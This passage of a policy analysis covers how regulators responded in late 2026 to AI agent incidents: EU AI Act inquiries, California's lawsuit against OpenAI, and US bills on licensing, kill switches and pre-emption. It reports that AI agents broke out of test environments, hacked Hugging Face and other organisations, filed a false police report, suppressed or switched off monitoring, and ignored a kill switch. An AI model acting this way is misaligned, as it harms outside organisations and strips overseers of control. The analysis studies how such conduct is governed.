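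The framework could also disappear quickly. A new president can revoke the order on their first day in office, as Trump did with Biden's 2023 order. The testing agreements last only as long as the companies consent. The export-control power is more durable because it comes from a statute. Unless a court or Congress limits that power, the next administration could drop the 30-day review and still send a letter like the one Anthropic received. Several bills in Congress would replace this discretion with rules.

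## The first investigations and lawsuits, August to December 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. About 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days in July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Anthropic found that its Claude model had got into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. More cases came to light in the autumn. OpenAI's models had taken non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and an Anthropic model had sent the Philadelphia police a false report, a case described in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four advocacy groups.

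These incidents gave authorities their first serious reason to use the new laws. By early December, the European Commission had questioned both companies under the AI Act, while California had sued OpenAI under general laws on business conduct and public nuisance.

### Questions from Brussels

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August, 22 days after it gained the power to compel answers. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their heavier duties. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

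Press accounts differ on when the Commission approached OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. Euronews reported on 14 October that the AI Office had sent the two companies requests after judging the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient. Bloomberg also puts the approach in October. But according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that specific questions about the incidents had gone out "on Friday", which was 6 November.

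The dates are compatible if the Commission sent general requests in August, approached the two companies about the incidents in October, and followed up with more detailed questions in November. Virkkunen mentioned only an initial request and the November questions, so the October approach may have been informal. Euronews may also have been describing the August requests, which the public knew little about at the time.

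In November the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires, but the office had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. She did not identify the cases the office had learned of from the press, so it remains unclear whether OpenAI told the office about the Hugging Face attack before announcing it publicly. The office has since gained other ways to hear about problems, including a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for businesses that build on other companies' models.

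On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, although the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing both companies' replies. The first Digital Services Act case, against X, took about two years from the start of the inquiry to the fine. At that pace, a decision on OpenAI or Anthropic would come around the end of 2028. The Commission could be quicker this time because it already has some of the evidence, but it first has to establish that the Act covers what happened.

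As far as is publicly known, the Commission had not fined any developer under the Act's rules for general-purpose models by 4 December. The enforcement lag for those rules was therefore at least 489 days, including 124 days in which the Commission could have imposed a fine.

### Whether the AI Act covers a model in testing

Lawyers cited in the Euronews report argue that the AI Act's exemption for research leaves the Commission without authority over testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes research models, gives them some support. Read literally, it does not yet cover a model that escapes from a laboratory the week before its launch.

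The Commission does not appear to have publicly explained its legal position. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, the company would have breached its duty to assess and reduce the risk that its agents would escape. That duty also covers the development of a released model, so a company could breach it through something that happened in a test.

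This argument works best for a model that is already on sale. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI was testing two models at the time of the attack, one of which was unreleased. The other was presumably GPT-5.6 Sol, which Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* names as one of the models involved. The US government had cleared GPT-5.6 for wide release by 8 July. If OpenAI was also offering it in the EU, the company could hardly claim that the model was not yet on the market. It could still argue that the agents ran on experimental versions that differed from the product its customers used.

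The argument is much weaker for a model that a company never releases, because the duty to assess development risks may never arise. If the lawyers are right, the Act covers a loss of control once customers have the model, but not in the laboratory, where the incidents of 2026 began. The Commission seems to take a broader view, since it asked in August about environments that models cannot break out of. The EU's courts can settle this only if the Commission makes a decision and a company appeals.

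### California's investigation and lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and then subpoenaed OpenAI. Accounts again differ on the dates. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* puts both steps in September, while IBTimes UK puts the subpoena in October. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), a press release posted late on 30 September and revised the next morning, says that the subpoena was served "yesterday" and the investigation announced "last month". Bonta therefore served the subpoena on 29 or 30 September and announced the investigation in August or September, depending on whether those words count from the posting or the revision.

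OpenAI responded that it looked forward to giving Bonta's office information about the incident, and that it had already strengthened its safeguards, notified affected organisations and published its findings, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

Bonta sued on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI announced the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while it trained and experimented with its models, yet assured the public that it tested them under strict control and constant oversight. In the weeks before the attack, the company allegedly ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only days later, when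 Hugging Face told it. The state also alleges that agents got administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK points out that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, and the figure depends on what OpenAI counts as losing control.

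OpenAI answered that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The objection has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have both found that their systems hacked into places they should not have. But TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September his office was also examining Anthropic, so other suits may follow. The advocacy groups had already sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together on 12 November. Even if every laboratory has the problem, that does not show that any one of them took adequate precautions against it.

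The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has cooperated. The company says it has engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office and published detailed technical and independent reports. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The state has an interest in making OpenAI look evasive, but its complaint is more believable because Euronews reported that the AI Office also found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

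### Why the suit rests on older laws

The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, the same two legal grounds that IBTimes UK and CBS News describe. Neither the title page nor the introduction mentions SB 53, and the state has not made a separate claim under it. The state could still argue that a breach of SB 53 was an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, which also covers unfair and fraudulent practices.

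The content of SB 53 explains this better than its timing, since the law had been in force for more than six months when the Hugging Face attack happened. SB 53 does not forbid careless testing, and the attack fits poorly with its definition of a reportable incident. Nobody has reported deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm from the attack, so the state would probably have to rely on the clause about models that deceive their developer, which would be hard to prove in court.

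The state's two claims avoid these problems. In the first, it argues that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents use other people's systems without authorisation. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can use this as evidence that the company's public assurances were misleading, without having to show that the policies were part of the company's SB 53 framework. In the second, the state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public bodies and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. This claim is probably the harder of the two, because much of the harm it describes has not happened.

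The remedies differ too. The complaint asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so against one defendant the state would need 400 violations to match SB 53's maximum penalty for a single one:

$1,000,000 ÷ $2,500 = 400

If a court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be small for a company of OpenAI's size:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

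The state could win a much larger sum if the court counted each misled customer as a separate violation. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. But the remedy most likely to matter is an injunction, a court order that could change how OpenAI tests its models. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants to force the company to change its business practices.

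The choice of laws suggests that SB 53 gave California little help with the first serious loss of control after it took effect. In August, OpenAI had said that the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*), though it had earlier opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Calling for a stricter law was also an easy way for OpenAI to show concern while it was under scrutiny, so the request is weak evidence of how much regulation it would accept.

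SB 53 may still help the state indirectly, because prosecutors can later compare every assurance a developer publishes under it with the company's conduct. That gives developers another reason to write vague frameworks.

A suit based on older laws also delays any ruling on what SB 53 requires. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. Unless the unfair-competition claim brings SB 53 into the case, other states will learn little from the suit about enforcing laws modelled on California's. A case over the disputed release of GPT-5.3-Codex would have tested SB 53 more directly, because the complaint about that release concerned a specific promise in OpenAI's framework.

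### Florida and the Federal Trade Commission

Florida has no law on frontier developers, but its attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked for a stricter remedy than any state frontier law provides. He first sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June, before the Hugging Face attack. Fortune (2026) reports that he accused them of marketing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks, including risks to children. He brought the case under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices.

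By the beginning of October he had also asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware. If a judge granted it, the injunction would come close to a development licence, although it would bind only one company and a higher court could overturn it. A temporary injunction can take effect before a trial, so this could be the fastest of the state actions. It is an ambitious use of a consumer law that doesn't cover how AI is trained or tested.

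By mid-November, at least eight states had sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbots had harmed children and other users. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. These cases concern a product on sale and would probably have gone ahead without the summer's incidents. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI in August under a similar state law, but that investigation may also be about chatbots.

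The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is investigating AI developers across the industry, including Anthropic and OpenAI. An FTC official confirmed the inquiry on 30 September, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot have prompted it. The confirmation came a day after Anthropic and OpenAI signed President Trump's voluntary accord. Unlike the accord, an FTC investigation can lead to legal action.

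### How the incidents came to light

Authorities learned about the incidents from several sources, and legally required reports were probably not the source that revealed the most. Hugging Face discovered the July attack and told OpenAI. OpenAI then published its own account, and Anthropic disclosed its three cases. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. Outside researchers found further incidents. California obtained the figure of more than 80 from OpenAI during its investigation.

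Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had received incident reports under the reporting duties. Reports to California are confidential, so the public doesn't know how many incidents OpenAI or Anthropic reported there. No authority has published an overall count. The advocacy groups write that reports of autonomous attacks and similar events grew from dozens to hundreds and then thousands across the industry. OpenAI's figure of more than 80 covers only one company, and OpenAI and the groups may define an incident differently.

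A shorter reporting deadline would not have helped much in the Hugging Face case, because the state deadlines depend on when the developer finds out, and OpenAI did not know about the attack until days later. NPR reports that the company later admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important. In October OpenAI also reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A duty to monitor agents properly would therefore be more useful than a faster deadline.

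The lawsuit could discourage voluntary disclosure, because California drew partly on OpenAI's own publications and would have had less to use if the company had published less. But the state also faults OpenAI for what it withheld, which gives other developers some reason to be open when an investigator asks. A legal duty to publish incidents would remove much of this dilemma, because companies could no longer choose how much to disclose.

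None of the authorities prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission's enforcement powers had not yet taken effect. California's law was in force, but state officials had no power to inspect OpenAI's test environment. The federal government's close review of GPT-5.6 before its wide release concerned who could use the model, but the attack came from OpenAI's own research. Even a strict system of pre-release approval could have missed it for the same reason. A development licence might have helped if it had required secure test environments and someone had checked them.

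The later response was also mostly up to the companies. OpenAI paused training after an agent got past several safeguards and failed to respond to a "kill switch", according to Tom's Hardware. The company chose to pause and could decide when to resume. Governor Newsom ordered research into such switches, but his order does not require developers to install one.

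## Licensing and approval bills before Congress in late 2026

By early December 2026, members of Congress had introduced several bills on frontier developers and circulated others as drafts or outlines, but none had become law. Most of these proposals would let a company release a model without permission and give officials a way to halt it later. A plan from Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, would require companies to get permission before release.

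| Proposal | Status | Companies covered | Who could stop a model | Stricter state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced 23 July as H.R. 9925 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Commerce Secretary | Mostly blocked |
| Trahan's revision of it | Outline, 19 November | Not yet in bill text | Not yet in bill text | Kept |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's Senate bill | Draft, unpublished in September | Developers of the most advanced models | Federal government | Blocked |
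| Anthropic's bill | Private draft | The largest developers | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | Partly blocked |
| National AI Charter Act | Outline, 1 October | "AI companies", not defined | Federal officials, before release | Kept |

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is stricter than any of these. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would stop work on systems above 10^25 operations until a new federal department was fully staffed and had its safety rules in place. Delays in setting up the department would prolong the pause.

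### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the most detailed proposal. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a report with each new model and to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI and taken in more than $50 million over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, register and hire a compliance auditor every year. The revenue threshold is much lower than California's, so the bill would cover a well-funded start-up with few customers.

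The top tier consists of companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They must hire an "independent verification organization", licensed by Commerce, to judge whether their precautions are good enough.

The bill counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whereas California's law counts it only if it causes death or injury. Under the bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report many of the more than 80 cases it disclosed to California's attorney general.

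A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks. The bill treats precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and has some probability, p, of causing $1 trillion in damage:

p × $1,000 billion < $20 billion, so p < 2%

One verifier might estimate p at 1% and pass the model, while another might estimate 3% and fail it. Nobody has a reliable way to choose between such estimates, so the result would depend heavily on the verifier's judgement.

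The duties would start at different times. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, for example, the dates would be:

- 1 March 2027: the emergency power to stop models, the limits on state law and the duty to publish model reports, because the bill sets no later date for them.
- 28 August 2027: Commerce's deadline for its rules on frameworks and verifiers, and for setting up a channel for incident reports.
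- 1 March 2028: frameworks, registration and compliance audits.
- A year after Commerce licenses the first verifier able to take a client: outside verification of the largest developers.

### The Senate draft and the kill switch bill

Senators John Thune (the majority leader), Ted Cruz (chair of the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) were negotiating a separate bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on people close to the talks. The draft would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

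A duty of care leaves the details open, so companies would learn what it required mainly from later rules or court cases. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing. Neither the standard of proof nor a start date was public in September.

Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, is narrower. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day. Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed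 the Hugging Face attack. But the bill probably would not have covered that attack, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others.

### Anthropic's draft and the charter plan

Anthropic shared its own draft bill with members of Congress in the autumn. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, says developers would test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review each developer regularly. The framework behind the draft covers a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or it spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

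Under the draft, the government could stop a model only if the danger was foreseeable, imminent and large enough to count as catastrophic under California's law (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

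This appears to give officials less power than Anthropic proposed in June. The company's June framework would have let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Two days after Anthropic published the framework, the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 off the market with a private letter. That may explain why the draft now requires a judge.

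Under Rep. Pramila Jayapal's plan, any AI company in the United States would "have to obtain a public charter", she says in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would approve the rest. Charters would need reapproval every ten years. Companies would also have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before releasing them.

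The outline covers much more than safety. A company could own AI systems or the infrastructure they run on, but not both, and its board would need a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, supports the plan and compares its terms to those that banks, drug makers and nuclear operators must meet.

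Neither Baker Botts nor Broadband Breakfast gives a start date for the proposal it describes.

### One release under both plans

Suppose a company worth $50 billion, with $2 billion a year in AI revenue, wants to release a model on 1 June. The model is good at finding weaknesses in the software that runs power grids. The company has added safeguards, but it can't tell from its tests whether a determined user could get past them.

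Under Anthropic's draft, the release might go as follows:

1. The company publishes its safety plan and its report on the model, then releases the model on 1 June. It needs nobody's permission.
2. On 10 June an outside evaluator gets past the safeguards and concludes that the risk is imminent. It must tell Commerce within 72 hours, by 13 June.
3. Commerce decides whether it can show a near-term risk of a cyberattack large enough to meet the threshold.
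4. If it can, it asks the judge to halt the model. Customers can keep using the model until the judge rules.
5. If the evidence doesn't convince the judge, the model stays on sale.

Under the charter plan, the company would need to start much earlier:

1. Congress approves the company's charter. Without it, the company may not operate at all.
2. The company submits the model, which officials class as high-risk, to a government testing facility.
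3. The company has to demonstrate that the model is safe. Its inconclusive tests are unlikely to be enough.
4. If officials haven't approved the model by 1 June, the company waits.
5. After release, federal inspectors can still order a shutdown.

If the evidence of risk is uncertain, the model would stay on sale under Anthropic's draft but be kept off the market under the charter plan. Such uncertainty is common. For example, Anthropic's tests of biological knowledge could neither prove nor rule out a serious risk.

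The two plans also differ in who bears the delay. Under Anthropic's draft, the public is exposed while Commerce prepares its case and the judge considers it. A judge can issue a temporary order within days, but the department first has to find convincing evidence about a model that someone else built. Under the charter plan, the company and its customers bear the delay. If the company submitted a model on 1 June and officials took ten months, the FDA's target for new drugs, the company could not release it until the following April, by which time a leading model may be out of date.

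Granting the charter could take longer than reviewing the model. A vote in Congress on a single company would invite lobbying from its rivals, and most legislators lack the expertise to judge technical evidence. One senator's objection was enough to end the chemical-plant security programme. Letting the new authority grant charters would avoid that problem without changing the burden of proof.

The FRONTIER Act would put the burden of proof on the government but let it act before proving its case. The Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination that a model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger were too urgent. For example, an order served on 14 June would take effect that day. The company could apply for a hearing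 by 24 June, and the Secretary would have to decide by 24 July whether "adequate evidence" supported the order. A final order issued that day would last until 22 October, so the model could be off the market for 130 days before the Secretary had to make a new finding.

The Secretary would defend the order before a hearing officer he could appoint himself. A court could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds, and could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The bill therefore gives the company much weaker protection than Anthropic's draft, under which a judge decides before the company has to take the model down. Anthropic's version also best fits the conditions courts have set for restrictions on speech, which include prompt review and a burden of proof on the government. The charter plan is the most exposed to a constitutional challenge.

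The FRONTIER Act would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That might have prevented the June letter to Anthropic. But officials could still restrict a model by giving another reason, and in June they cited a rule about foreign military intelligence.

OpenAI's June blueprint is closer to the drug law of 1938. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, a government centre would have to test each model before release but could not block the release, and the company could release the model if the centre missed its deadline. A shortage of testers would therefore favour the company.

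### Standards written by developers

Most of these proposals rely partly on safety plans that developers write for themselves. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that companies shouldn't write the rules that bind them when they benefit from weak oversight. It says that each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented this. The clearest example is Anthropic, which withdrew its pledge to pause.

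The usual reply is that developers know the most about their models and that government standards would quickly go out of date. ARI accepts that companies' expertise should inform the rules but wants the government to have the final say. The Institute for Security and Technology identifies a more basic problem, the lack of agreed methods for measuring loss of control or self-improvement. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the government would develop these methods with the companies it would be measuring, so even a government standard could depend heavily on the developers.

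Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce sets the minimum, the developer fills in the details and a licensed outside verifier judges the result. This is a reasonable compromise in principle, but the penalties are weaker than the arrangement suggests. After a critical assessment, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the verifier then gives an opinion on that response. The bill penalises a developer that fails to hire a verifier, give it access or answer it, but doesn't expressly penalise one that answers and rejects the advice. Commerce could correct this in its rules.

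### Pre-emption

Supporters of a single federal rulebook argue that companies can't follow a different law in every state. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an industry estimate that displacing state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster AI adoption, based on its own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, and replacing only the three on frontier developers would save much less because they share most of their definitions.

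The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Critics said the draft would replace "a state floor with a federal ceiling", in the words of Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July bill's clause on state laws is narrower, covering disclosure, outside checks and incident reports on catastrophic risk, but it has no end date. The bill does not override general laws, so California's suit against OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance could probably continue.

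The wording leaves some doubt about whether states could still enforce existing laws. States could not "adopt or enforce" rules that impose "new substantive obligations", and California might argue that the duties in SB 53 are not new. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, which would help a company argue the opposite.

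The clause's timing is a more serious problem. If it blocked SB 53 from 1 March 2027, California could no longer enforce that law's framework rules, and the federal ones would not apply for another year. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, called the bill the strongest federal proposal yet in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. However, it wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Adding one sentence to delay the clause would fix this with little disadvantage to anyone.

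Trahan moved towards the critics' position on 19 November with an outline that would override only state laws weaker than the federal rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she also planned to expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Lieu is drafting a testing and audit bill that would also treat federal rules as a minimum. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released another outline on the same day as Trahan's (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

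A federal minimum protects the public from a weak national law, but it leaves in place most of the variation between state laws that companies want Congress to remove, so they would have much less reason to support a bill.

### The supply of qualified auditors

ARI says there is no independent private market for checking frontier developers yet. It wants the government to do the checks first and gradually hand them over to approved private firms as they become available. The Institute for Security and Technology likewise thinks a government team could be faster and more independent while there are only about five leading developers.

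The number of reports would be small. The FRONTIER Act requires at least one assessment every six months, so five companies would need:

5 × 2 = 10 reports a year

Finding people to write them is harder, because verifiers must show that they are independent of the AI industry, which employs many of the people who know how to test these models.

The bill is designed to allow for a slow start. Verification becomes compulsory one year after the Commerce Department licenses a verifier that has room for a client, and verifiers can subcontract specialised work. Verifiers are immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, which should attract new firms but gives them less reason to be careful. They can still lose their licence if a model they approved turns out to be too dangerous.

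Once Commerce licensed a single verifier, even a small one with room for one client, the countdown to the duty would start for every company in the top tier. The duty would never begin if Commerce licensed nobody, although the bill would already have displaced Illinois' audit law. Large developers would still need a yearly compliance audit, but it would check only whether they followed their own frameworks.

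A government team would have staffing problems of its own, as the EU's AI Office has found. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the work the new Under Secretary would have to do, from licensing verifiers to reviewing incident reports. The bill provides no budget for this work apart from fees to cover the cost of registration. The June draft would have given Commerce's testing centre $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Another bill split off from that draft may supply the money, but Congress would have to pass it too.

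### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The new members include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and now wants federal safety standards with independent checks.

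The current bills lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By late November, Trahan was rewriting the bill. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-highest post, still wants to pass the kill switch bill before the session ends.

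President Trump is the main obstacle after January. He has encouraged companies to police themselves and resisted anything that might hold the industry back, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). His June order also ruled out using its testing scheme as a basis for compulsory licensing. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber if every member votes, or 290 representatives and 67 senators:

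290 − 259 = 31 House Republicans

67 − 56 = 11 Senate Republicans

Even without a veto, a bill would normally need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to support it. Several Republicans have sponsored AI safety bills, but co-sponsoring a bill is much easier than voting to override a president of one's own party.

A deal would probably have to give Trump some of the pre-emption he asked for in March. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AP that Democrats might do well to align their bills with the White House's March framework, though this could disappoint their voters. Democrats also disagree about whether to create a special committee on AI, which their incoming committee leaders have lobbied against to protect their own authority.

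Requirements for disclosure and outside audits have the best chance of becoming law. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that both the large developers and safety advocates already supported them. A charter requirement has almost no chance before January 2029, while Trump can still veto it.
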